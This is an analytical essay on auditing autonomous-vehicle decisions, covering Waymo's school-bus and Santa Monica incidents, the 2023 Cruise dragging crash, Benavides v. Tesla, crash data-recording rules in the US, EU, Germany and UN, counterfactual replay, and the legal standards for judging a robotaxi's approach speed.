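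The regulator's main reason is that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the filing, notes that the total is confidential. The majority is hard to interpret without the total, especially since the period after the fix included far more school weeks than the period before it. Most incidents could have come after the fix even if the number per week had fallen sharply. The later incidents do show, however, that the behaviour continued after the fix.

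Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If so, the improvement in Austin is probably real. Roughly 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November. With no citations in those weeks, the weekly rate is below about 0.15 at 95% confidence, compared with about 1.5 in autumn 2025. That is a drop of about tenfold or more, provided the cars met about as many buses each week and the district kept filming and citing as before.

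The claim is less well supported elsewhere. Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depend on someone happening to film a violation, so a lack of citations there may mean only that nobody did. Waymo itself also made the claim, which doesn't establish how many passes went uncited.

### Which part failed

Four kinds of failure could put a car past a signalling bus, and the public evidence for them is uneven.

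| Possible failure | Public evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the car misses the bus or its signals | Waymo's explanation for Atlanta; the cars that halted beside a bus | What the cars detected, and when |
| Rule: the car detects the signals but another rule prevails | Waymo's recall report | Which passes this caused beyond the 12 citations |
| Human advice: an agent gives a wrong answer | The NTSB's account of 12 January | What the agent could see, and how often agents are wrong |
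| Repair: the fix fails or leaves other causes in place | Incidents after 17 November 2025 | Whether the old defect returned or other causes remained |

The human error is the best established, because the NTSB had video of the bus and a record of the exchange, but the agency has not yet determined the probable cause. The agent may have had a poor view, and Waymo's design may have given a single answer too much weight over what the car's own sensors detected. The software may have sent the question because it was unsure about the signals, or it may send one whenever it meets a stopped bus, so the question does not establish that the car had a perception problem.

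Waymo is the only source for the ranking error. Its account is plausible, since the company was admitting a defect and described how it arose, but outsiders cannot check it against the logs. The error also may not explain the Atlanta case. The recall report dates the first known event to the same day, 22 September, but does not name a city and describes a car that slowed to 5 mph. According to NHTSA, the car in Atlanta stopped. If the two are the same event, Waymo has given two different reasons for it.

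Riggs, a commentator who looked into the Austin cases, told KQED that they are "not precisely the same" and that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). Riggs also argued that a fleet that receives software patches shouldn't repeat an error. Both points can be true, and together they make the repair harder to judge, because a patch for one cause won't prevent a pass that has another cause.

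NHTSA had already asked for evidence that would distinguish between the possible causes. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, it requested the number of stopped school buses each vehicle had encountered and the criteria a car or a remote agent uses to decide whether to proceed. For each incident, it also asked for video together with the car's planned paths and its predictions of other road users' movements, and for any exchange with remote assistance. An investigator could use this material to check whether the software had registered the bus's signals when the car moved off, and whether a rule or a person had overridden them.

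## Recovering the records and reconstructing the decision

NHTSA's request to Waymo for planned paths and predictions can succeed only if the cars recorded them and the company kept them. Anyone who investigates a crash needs such records, because the outcome alone rarely explains the decision. Suppose a car passes a cyclist at 0.8 metres, and the cyclist swerves and falls under its wheels. The software may have placed the cyclist half a metre too far to the right, which is a perception error. Or it may have estimated everything correctly and applied a weight that left the cyclist with most of the risk, which is a judgment someone at the company made.

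### What the car has to record

To distinguish these explanations, an auditor needs a decision log with seven kinds of record.

| Record | What an auditor can learn from it about the close pass |
|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar data | Whether the cyclist was visible, and from when |
| Detected objects | Where the software placed the cyclist, and how certain it was |
| Predictions | Whether it expected the cyclist to ride straight or swerve |
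| Rejected trajectories and their costs | Whether a wider pass was available, and which term ruled it out |
| Weights, risk limits and order of rules | How much the cyclist's risk counted against delay |
| Software, network and map versions | Which code to rerun, and whether the map had the lane in the right place |
| Remote-assistance messages | What the car asked, what the agent could see and what the agent answered |

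The trajectories the planner rejected matter most for an ethical question. If the log contains only the chosen path, an auditor can't tell whether the planner rejected a wider pass or never generated one.

An end-to-end network may never produce a list of candidate trajectories. The log should then contain the network's exact inputs and outputs, any random seeds, and every trajectory that a separate checking layer rejected. If the model outputs an explanation, the log should include that too, though the explanation may not give the real cause of the decision.

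### What the law makes cars record

Few of these records are compulsory. American law does not require an event data recorder, but a car that has one must meet a federal standard. The recorder stores a few seconds of speed, braking and accelerator position, along with seat-belt and airbag data, but not what the car detected around it. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that lengthens the pre-crash recording from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten.

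The American trigger also suits crashes between vehicles better than crashes with cyclists. The recorder has to save its data only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds, or if an airbag or similar device deploys. In the earlier example of a 1,500 kg car hitting a cyclist at 50 km/h, the impact changed the car's speed by less than 2 km/h. The recorder may therefore not have to save any data from a crash that kills a cyclist.

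The UN's rules for event data recorders exclude the location, the driver's identity, and the date and time of the crash from the recorded data, according to the text on EUR-Lex. A 2026 proposal to adapt the rules to driverless vehicles keeps similar exclusions, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*. This protects privacy, but an auditor has to match the recording to the crash by other means.

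A second UN device, the data storage system for automated driving, records whether the driver or the system was in control. Under Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, it stores when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. If a car carries only these two devices, an auditor can establish its speed, its braking and whether the system was driving, but not why the system drove as it did.

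*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists 17 occurrences that a fully automated vehicle must record, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, messages to and from a remote operator, and intentional lane crossings. For each one, the car stores the date, time, position and software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. The recorded time may be wrong by up to a second in either direction, and a planner that replans ten times a second makes about 20 decisions in that two-second window.

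The car has to record a lane crossing only if it is followed within 30 seconds by a collision, an emergency manoeuvre, an aborted lane change or a trigger of the event data recorder. It could cross a solid line to pass every cyclist on its route without having to record any of the crossings, unless one of these events followed. In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed the rules, mainly for automated parking, but left this list unchanged.

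Section 1g of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the keeper of a driverless car to store data on its position, speed, acceleration and software status, the weather and surroundings, and any commands sent from outside. The duty applies after accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves, and whenever the human supervisor intervenes. Near-accidents are useful to an auditor because they are more common than crashes and involve the same kind of decision.

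The UN regulations of June 2026 come closest to requiring a record of the scene as the car detected it. UN News reports that every vehicle must have a data storage system whose records are available for oversight. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the regulation on vehicle approval as No. 185 and summarises the working group's papers. According to those summaries, the group's guidance calls for time-stamped events, such as leaving the operational design domain, and for continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the group agreed on a definition of "detected objects" and made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. The group has not yet settled how to treat near misses.

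| Rule | Speed and braking | Who was driving | What the car detected | Rejected trajectories and costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Only through a separate event data recorder | Yes | No | No |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1g | Yes | Yes | Weather and surroundings | No |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes | Yes | Images and detected objects | None listed in the guidance |

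Some in the industry think the new rules already demand too much. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European association of car-parts suppliers, warns that "excessive or non-essential data retention" could inflate cloud storage costs. That worry is reasonable for video, but much less so for the scores a planner gives to candidate trajectories. If a planner compares 1,000 trajectories ten times a second and stores 20 four-byte numbers for each, thirty seconds of data takes up 24 megabytes, about as much as a short phone video.

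### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that robots and autonomous systems should carry a fuller recorder, equivalent to an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of the system's internal state so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

The name overstates what the recorder would do, since it would only store material for a later ethical assessment. The proposal also covers robots of every kind, so someone has to decide what "relevant" internal state means for a car. A recorder that stored the planner's speed commands but not the trajectories it rejected might fit the proposal and still be useless for judging a close pass.

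Winfield later chaired the group that drafted IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. A developer can commit to a level for investigators, and an outsider can check whether the car reaches it. However, the standard is voluntary, and a car that provides clear explanations to passengers may still provide very little information to investigators.

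### Who holds the log and who can demand it

A robotaxi company usually owns the car, controls the servers, and employs or contracts the remote agents, so it holds nearly every copy of the log. Under a 2015 US law, the data in an event data recorder belongs to the vehicle's owner or lessee. This protects private motorists, but after a robotaxi crash it generally makes the data the property of the company under investigation.

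The UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* requires the data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the company stores it in the car or elsewhere. This makes the data easier to read but does not by itself entitle an injured cyclist to a copy.

Authorities have stronger powers than an injured person does. NHTSA can demand documents from a manufacturer, the NTSB can issue subpoenas, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a company's permit. In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority can require the keeper of a driverless car to hand over the data stored under section 1g. An injured person in the United States normally has to sue and then request the log through discovery.

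The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make civil claims easier in the EU for products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. A company may well regard its planner's weights as trade secrets. The court has to consider that interest when it sets the scope of disclosure, and can order measures to keep the weights confidential. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a file of several hundred thousand trajectories.

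If the company fails to disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a case is so technical that a defect is excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the claimant may only need to show that a defect is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

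The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company has. If its cars never stored rejected trajectories, the company does not breach this duty by failing to produce them, so a cautious lawyer has reason to advise against recording them. But without a log, the company will find it hard to rebut a presumption of defect, and with a good one it may be able to show that every alternative was more dangerous.

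How well this works will depend on national law. By September 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into their laws, according to Baird (2026), while Germany's bill was still in parliament. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that the national drafts already differed on how much a company must disclose.

### Reconstructing a decision

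The first step is to preserve the evidence before the car or the company overwrites it. Under the EU rules, a full recorder deletes its oldest entries first. The auditor needs the car's storage, the copies on company servers and the remote agent's screen recordings. The auditor also needs the software build, the network's parameters, the map and the sensor calibration as they were at the time of the crash, because a fleet may receive an update the following week. Making a digital fingerprint of each file when it is copied lets others confirm later that nobody has altered it.

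Next, the auditor puts all the records on one clock. A camera, a lidar and a remote-assistance centre may each keep slightly different time. If the centre's clock is half a second off, the car can appear to have moved before the agent answered when it actually moved afterwards. A visible event that several sensors captured, such as a traffic light changing, can help the auditor align the records.

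The auditor then replays the recording through the same software without changing anything. If the planner chooses the same trajectory as it did on the road, the replay is a fair basis for further tests. A modular planner with a fixed formula may reproduce its choice exactly when given the same inputs.

A trained network may not repeat its original decision when investigators replay the recorded inputs. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may add the parts in a different order each time, which can change the result because the numbers are rounded. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting first gives 1. Errors inside a network are usually far smaller, but they can change which of two trajectories with nearly equal scores the software chooses. Some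 models also start from random numbers. Others carry over information from before the recording began, or plan with whichever camera image has arrived by the deadline, which may be a different one if the computer is busy.

For these reasons the auditor should rerun the unchanged recording many times and report how often the software makes the original choice again. The next step is counterfactual replay, in which the auditor changes one input and reruns the recording. The figures below are for the close pass and are invented.

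| Version of the recording | Close pass chosen, out of 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97 |
| Oncoming car removed | 5 |
| Cyclist's estimated risk raised by half | 96 |

The oncoming car evidently made the difference. The result for the cyclist's risk is more troubling. Raising that risk by half changed almost nothing, and a developer who claims that the car weighs it would have to explain why.

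*According to Whose Morals?* points out that it is difficult to explain after an accident why a deep-learning system acted as it did. Counterfactual replay partly avoids this difficulty, because it can identify a fact that changed the decision without needing an explanation in words.

Removing one factor at a time can mislead the auditor when two factors would each have been enough to cause the decision. Suppose the oncoming car and a rule against crossing the solid line would each have ruled out the wide pass. Removing only the car then changes nothing, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the car played no part. To detect this, the auditor has to remove both factors together as well as separately. The results also become less reliable after the first changed decision, as they do in simulated tests that replay recorded traffic.

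The report should separate what the car recorded, what the auditor recalculated and what the auditor inferred, and it should give the spread of the results. If the close pass occurred in 60 of 100 unchanged runs and 52 of 100 altered ones, the change may have had no effect, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Repeated runs measure only the variation in the software, so they can't show whether the cyclist's recorded position was right.

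### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

The most thoroughly documented failure of a driverless car's judgment happened in San Francisco at 9:29 p.m. A human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, and its driver fled. The impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise says it later commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from the two reports.

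| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened | What the robotaxi's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The pedestrian was in the Nissan's path | Predicted paths that could cross, but did not consider a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph | Kept its speed |
| −0.8 | She entered the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Sped up slightly |
| 0 | The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph | Classified the collision as a side impact |
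| 1.8 | The car stopped with her underneath | Began to pull over about 0.05 seconds later |
| 5.8 | The wheels were slipping against her legs | Detected the slip and began to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest after dragging her about 20 feet | Had still not recognised that anyone was trapped |

Pulling over greatly worsened the pedestrian's injuries, although it is usually sensible after a minor collision because it clears the road and reduces the risk of a second crash. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the narrow sense. The car carried out the manoeuvre its designers intended for a side impact, but this was not a side impact. A mapping error also contributed to its decision to move.

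Koopman criticizes the car's decision to move as well as the misclassification. The software had braked for something it treated as a possible vulnerable road user, then lost track of it. Koopman argues that this uncertainty should have been enough to keep the car still until a remote agent could look. An agent connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving by then. On this view, the developers gave too much weight to avoiding blocked traffic relative to the risk to a person's life, and better perception would only have hidden that mistake. The argument is persuasive because waiting would have delayed other drivers by only a few seconds.

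News accounts can give a different impression of the same evidence. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. But Exponent also found that, nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the predicted paths were already consistent with a collision. The car had the data for a warning but lacked software to produce one from it. Exponent found that the robotaxi's failure to anticipate her entering its lane contributed to the crash, and calculated that it would have avoided her completely if it had started braking as soon as she did.

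Cruise supplied another counterfactual when it recalled the software of 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to the regulator, NHTSA, Cruise said that the car "would have remained stationary" with the update. This counterfactual puts new software in the original situation, so it supports the repair but doesn't isolate the cause. To isolate it, an auditor would keep the old software, correct only its classification of the collision and see whether the car remained stationary, then repeat the test correcting only the map.

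The crash is also a useful test of the recording rules. A record based on the EU's list would have shown a detected collision followed by a minimal risk manoeuvre, the EU's term for stopping the vehicle in a safe condition, and the car would have looked like it behaved correctly. Camera images recorded under the UN's rules would have covered most of the dragging, but not the last 1.8 seconds before the car came to rest. Three minutes after the crash, the robotaxi sent its remote staff a 14-second video that ended before the pullover, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that the car hit the pedestrian and stopped.

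Several officials learned of the dragging late. Cruise staff discussed it in a message at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees, including the chief executive, knew of it by the time the company met regulators. City officials watched the full video that day and discussed the dragging. Cruise did not show the full video or mention the dragging at its meeting with NHTSA, and it omitted the dragging from its first two written reports to the agency. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintains that Cruise did not disclose it at their meeting either. Quinn Emanuel's report attributes this partly to a poor internet connection, but its investigators did not interview the department's staff.

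The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned and nine other executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In November 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

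Even this record has gaps. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise released Exponent's analysis with passages blacked out, including the direction the pedestrian was moving when the Nissan hit her. Koopman found no mention of a systematic effort to preserve the vehicle's configuration or the communication logs, beyond a download of data from the car. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the most favourable picture possible. The unfavourable findings are therefore the most credible, since the company had little reason to invent them.

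### The disputed data in Benavides v. Tesla

Cruise had the evidence and failed to volunteer it, but in *Benavides v. Tesla* the parties disputed whether the evidence still existed. The case concerned Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that requires human supervision. On 25 April 2019 in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee's Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for a dropped phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked SUV.

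The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that their expert recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer, which showed that the car had uploaded a record of the crash to Tesla's servers. Tesla said that it had made an honest mistake and had not thought the data was there. The plaintiffs could challenge the company's account only because the computer had survived. An auditor who accepts a manufacturer's export of the log, without examining the hardware or the record of uploads, cannot check the manufacturer's account in this way.

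In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, and the company's share of the damages was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The verdict is not a finding that Tesla concealed data. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company in July. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). In its own brief, the Chamber objects to the size of the punitive award and to the idea that carmakers must adopt non-standard safety features, so the court may decide the case without addressing what happened to the data.

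## Judging whether the decision was right

Even a complete log shows only what a car did. To decide whether it did the right thing, people usually compare it with a real or modelled human driver, called a reference driver. Different reference drivers can lead to opposite verdicts on the same event. The crash in which a Waymo car hit a pedestrian who came out from behind a tall SUV is a useful case because Waymo and its critics agree on most of the facts.

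### The crash in Santa Monica

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl arriving at school in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, the car, now empty, had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school and turned left onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went to its front and ran across the road behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

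A 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, where the limit was 25 mph. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked too, while the NTSB says it was in the queue. This difference should hardly affect how carefully a car passes, since children may get out of vehicles in either position.

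The NTSB's account gives no impact speed, so Waymo is the only public source for the claim that the car had slowed to under 6 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school during drop-off. Waymo estimates that an attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, but that doesn't establish whether the car was cautious enough.

### How the attentive driver works

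Waymo's post does not name its model, but KQED links the claim to NIEON, a modelled, unimpaired human driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes NIEON as never distracted or tired, which makes it a higher standard than the average motorist.

NIEON's reaction time varies with the situation, whereas many older models give every driver a fixed one. It is measured from when something contradicts the driver's expectations. Analysts write down what the driver expects at first (in this case, perhaps, that nobody will step out of the queue) and the surprising alternative (a child is crossing). They then mark when evidence of the alternative begins and when it is complete. A statistical model fitted to real driving converts that interval into a response time. Once that time has passed, the modelled driver brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², with or without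 swerving.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's software with NIEON on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the 16 simulated conflicts that called for emergency action, the software avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. All four researchers worked for Waymo and the sample is small, but the result is plausible because a computer can react faster than a person once it has detected a hazard.

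Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON "inherits the pre-conflict movements" of the car under test, including its speed. They designed it this way to measure emergency reactions separately from the caution that prevents emergencies. The comparison therefore doesn't assess how the car approached the conflict, and can never show that it was going too fast. If the Waymo car had approached the queue at 25 mph, the modelled human would have done so too.

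If Waymo used NIEON in the same way for Santa Monica, its 14 mph figure is the impact speed for an attentive human who was also driving at 17 mph. At a steady deceleration of 8.3 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 3 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes about 1.1 metres. The modelled human therefore starts braking 1.9 metres, or a quarter of a second, later than the car. If the human reacted a tenth of a second sooner, the impact speed would fall to about 11.5 mph, and a tenth of a second later it would rise to about 16 mph. Waymo's post gives neither the response time nor a margin of error.

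### Separating reaction from approach speed

A car that brakes steadily loses speed according to this formula:

impact speed² = approach speed² − 2 · b · d

Here b is the braking rate and d is the distance over which the car brakes. For the Waymo car, braking reduced the squared speed by 17² − 6² = 253, with speeds in miles per hour. A car that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been travelling below about 15.9 mph, the square root of 253. At 15 mph, which was the speed limit 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped with about a foot to spare.

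The modelled human's later braking removed only 17² − 14² = 93. The table applies both figures to other approach speeds.

| Approach speed | Impact speed with the Waymo car's reaction | Impact speed with the modelled human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit at the crash site) | 19 mph | 23 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 7 mph |
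| 9 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

Waymo's claim holds in every row with a collision, because the car reacts faster than the modelled human. But approach speed matters just as much. The modelled human would have matched the car's 6 mph impact by approaching at about 11 mph.

These figures assume that braking is equally hard at every speed, that it begins at the same point on the road and that the girl follows the same path at the same time. The second assumption is unfair to slower drivers, who travel less far while they react. If the Waymo car took 0.2 seconds to begin braking, for instance, the threshold would rise from 15.9 to about 16.1 mph.

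The third assumption matters more. The girl came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it. A slightly slower car might have missed her by arriving later. But a different speed earlier in the trip would have changed where the car was when she ran out, so nobody can say exactly what would have happened.

Some local coverage makes claims that the evidence doesn't support. In *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier because it was doing 17 mph just after leaving a 15 mph zone, but it had recently turned at a stop sign and may still have been accelerating. Going from 15 to 17 mph in 20 feet requires an acceleration of only about 1 m/s², which is ordinary for a car pulling away. The car's speed record would show whether it was speeding in the zone.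 Newton also reports that the NTSB found the car had not behaved recklessly, but the agency's preliminary account contains no such finding and leaves the probable cause open.

### A reference driver that anticipates danger

In June 2026, five months after the crash, Waymo (2026) introduced a model called ReD (Reference Driver). The company says ReD can represent how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict at all. If so, it could address the question that NIEON leaves out.

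*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated driver who predicts several possible paths for another vehicle and at first favours those that follow traffic norms. A measure of surprise builds up as events depart from what the driver expects and prefers. When it reaches a threshold, the driver makes a new plan. The best plan is the one with the lowest "expected free energy", which reflects how far the expected outcome is from the driver's preferences and how much the driver would learn.

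The preferences include keeping to a desired speed, avoiding collisions and maintaining a safety margin. These can conflict, so someone has to decide how much weight the modelled driver gives each, just as an engineer sets the weights in a planner's cost function. A ReD driver that strongly prefers to keep its speed would pass a school queue faster than one that strongly prefers a safety margin. The researchers set the parameters by hand so that the model would reproduce human behaviour in two scenarios, then tested it in a third without changing them.

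Their tests do not yet support using ReD to judge the Santa Monica crash. In all three scenarios the hazard is another car, which brakes ahead, cuts across from the opposite lane or fails to give way at a junction. None includes a pedestrian, let alone a hidden one. The assumption that others follow the norms until they visibly break them also suits cars in lanes better than children outside a school, where a careful driver slows down because children may not follow the rules.

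Waymo's announcement does not include a ReD result for the crash. The company has released research code under a non-commercial licence, so university researchers could extend the model to pedestrians and see what approach speed it produces. An outside check would be valuable because four of the seven researchers behind the model work at Waymo, and the company now uses ReD to assess its own cars.

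### What the law requires

Under traffic law, complying with the posted limit does not settle whether 17 mph was lawful. The car was driving 8 mph below the limit at the crash site, and police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. But California's basic speed law forbids any speed that is unreasonable for the conditions, even one below the posted limit. Pedestrians outside a crosswalk must yield to traffic that is dangerously close, though drivers still owe them due care.

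Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles designed to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act itself does not specify a speed or reaction time for such a driver. The government called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

Existing British rules give some idea of what the phrase means. Careless driving is an offence, defined as driving that falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and the Highway Code advises drivers to go slowly past parked vehicles because children may run out. A British assessor would therefore have good reason to consider the car's speed before the girl appeared. A self-driving car's insurer must generally compensate the people the car injures even if nobody is proved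 to be at fault, so an injured child's compensation would not normally depend on that assessment.

In an American negligence case, the main question would be whether the company took reasonable care. A well-known formula from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand treats a failure to take a precaution as negligent if:

B < P · L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Courts do not usually calculate these quantities, but the formula closely resembles a planner's trade-off between delay and risk. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph along a 100-metre queue takes about 5.5 seconds. Suppose that, once in 100,000 passes, a child runs out at a moment when the lower speed would prevent a collision. The fleet would then lose about 150 hours of travel time for each collision it prevented, and most people would probably accept that. If this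 happened only once in 100 million passes, the fleet would lose about 17 years per collision prevented, and the answer would be less obvious.

The girl's lawyers could also argue that the design was defective, if the court treated the driving software as a product. Under one test from *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of California's Supreme Court, the plaintiff first shows that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Waymo would have to justify the approach speed it chose, and could not rely only on evidence that the car braked faster than a human driver.

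### Which human should be the measure

Koopman, the safety researcher who analysed the Cruise crash, accepts part of Waymo's method. *The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022), an earlier post on Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy, calls it sensible to require a driverless car to be at least as good as NIEON, but adds that a safe car must also avoid mistakes that people would be unlikely to make, such as failing to be cautious when caution is needed.

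In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman (2026) applies this argument to the Santa Monica crash. A child appearing between vehicles at drop-off is foreseeable, so a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down. Koopman makes the same point about a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver who noticed someone in the parked car might have slowed down or moved over before the door opened.

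Quick reactions are a poor substitute for such caution. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman observes that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Koopman also suggests that a careful driver might have taken another route. That argument is weaker because the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school, so avoiding the area would have meant refusing the trip.

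Waymo's defenders compare the car with actual human drivers. Riggs told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, Leonora Camner, a parent who campaigns for safer streets, similarly argues that distracted and speeding human drivers are the more persistent danger to children. In the same article, Teamsters leaders call for California to suspend Waymo's permit, though they also object to robotaxis as a threat to workers' jobs.

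Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, defends driverless cars more broadly in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. He argues that most drivers believe they are better than average, so they judge the cars against an idealised version of themselves. He cites Waymo's figure of 93% fewer pedestrian injuries than human drivers cause on the same roads. This is a strong reason to let the cars operate, but an unsafe approach speed, like the school-bus violations, may hardly affect such figures.

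Slotkin's point about idealised drivers exposes a gap in the critics' case. Koopman may well be right that careful people slow down beside a school queue, but the public debate contains no measurements of how much they slow down. The NTSB has video from a school surveillance camera, and if it shows enough of the street, investigators could measure how fast other drivers passed the queue. The measurements would show how many drivers, if any, slow down as the critics say careful people do, but not what speed is right, because many of those drivers may have been careless.

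Supporters have exaggerated too. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) reports that many people on X defended Waymo by saying that a human driver would have left the girl gravely injured or probably dead. Waymo itself estimated that a human driver would have hit her at 14 mph. A 2011 study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated that the average pedestrian's risk of death reaches 10% at an impact speed of 23 mph. The difference between 6 and 14 mph still matters because the car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed.

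The newsletter Changing Lanes argues that robotaxis, as commercial vehicles, should meet the standard that people apply to professionals such as bus drivers. It acknowledges that a stricter standard could delay deployment, leaving more of the driving to people who are drunk or distracted, and could push companies to avoid busy streets where any crash would be hard to defend. But the objection about delay would justify any system that was better than average, however it behaved around children, and few people would accept that.

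### Judging with hindsight

Someone who knows that the girl ran out will find it hard to judge the car's speed as if she had not. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed this effect in a 1995 experiment about whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. About three quarters of the participants who judged beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who judged after a flood had occurred found the decision not to pay for precautions negligent.

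California's test for defects partly allows hindsight. In *Barker*, the court described a jury that decides "through hindsight" whether a design carries "excessive preventable danger". Negligence depends instead on what a reasonable person could have foreseen at the time. The same 17 mph could therefore be reasonable under the negligence test but still be judged a defect under *Barker*.

The newsletter Changing Lanes warns that if people define reasonable driving only after each crash, no driverless system can ever be cleared, because it could always have been more careful. But it thinks this worry matters little in the Santa Monica case, because the school, the children and the crossing guard were there before the girl appeared. Their presence is a convincing reason to slow down, but it does not establish by how much.

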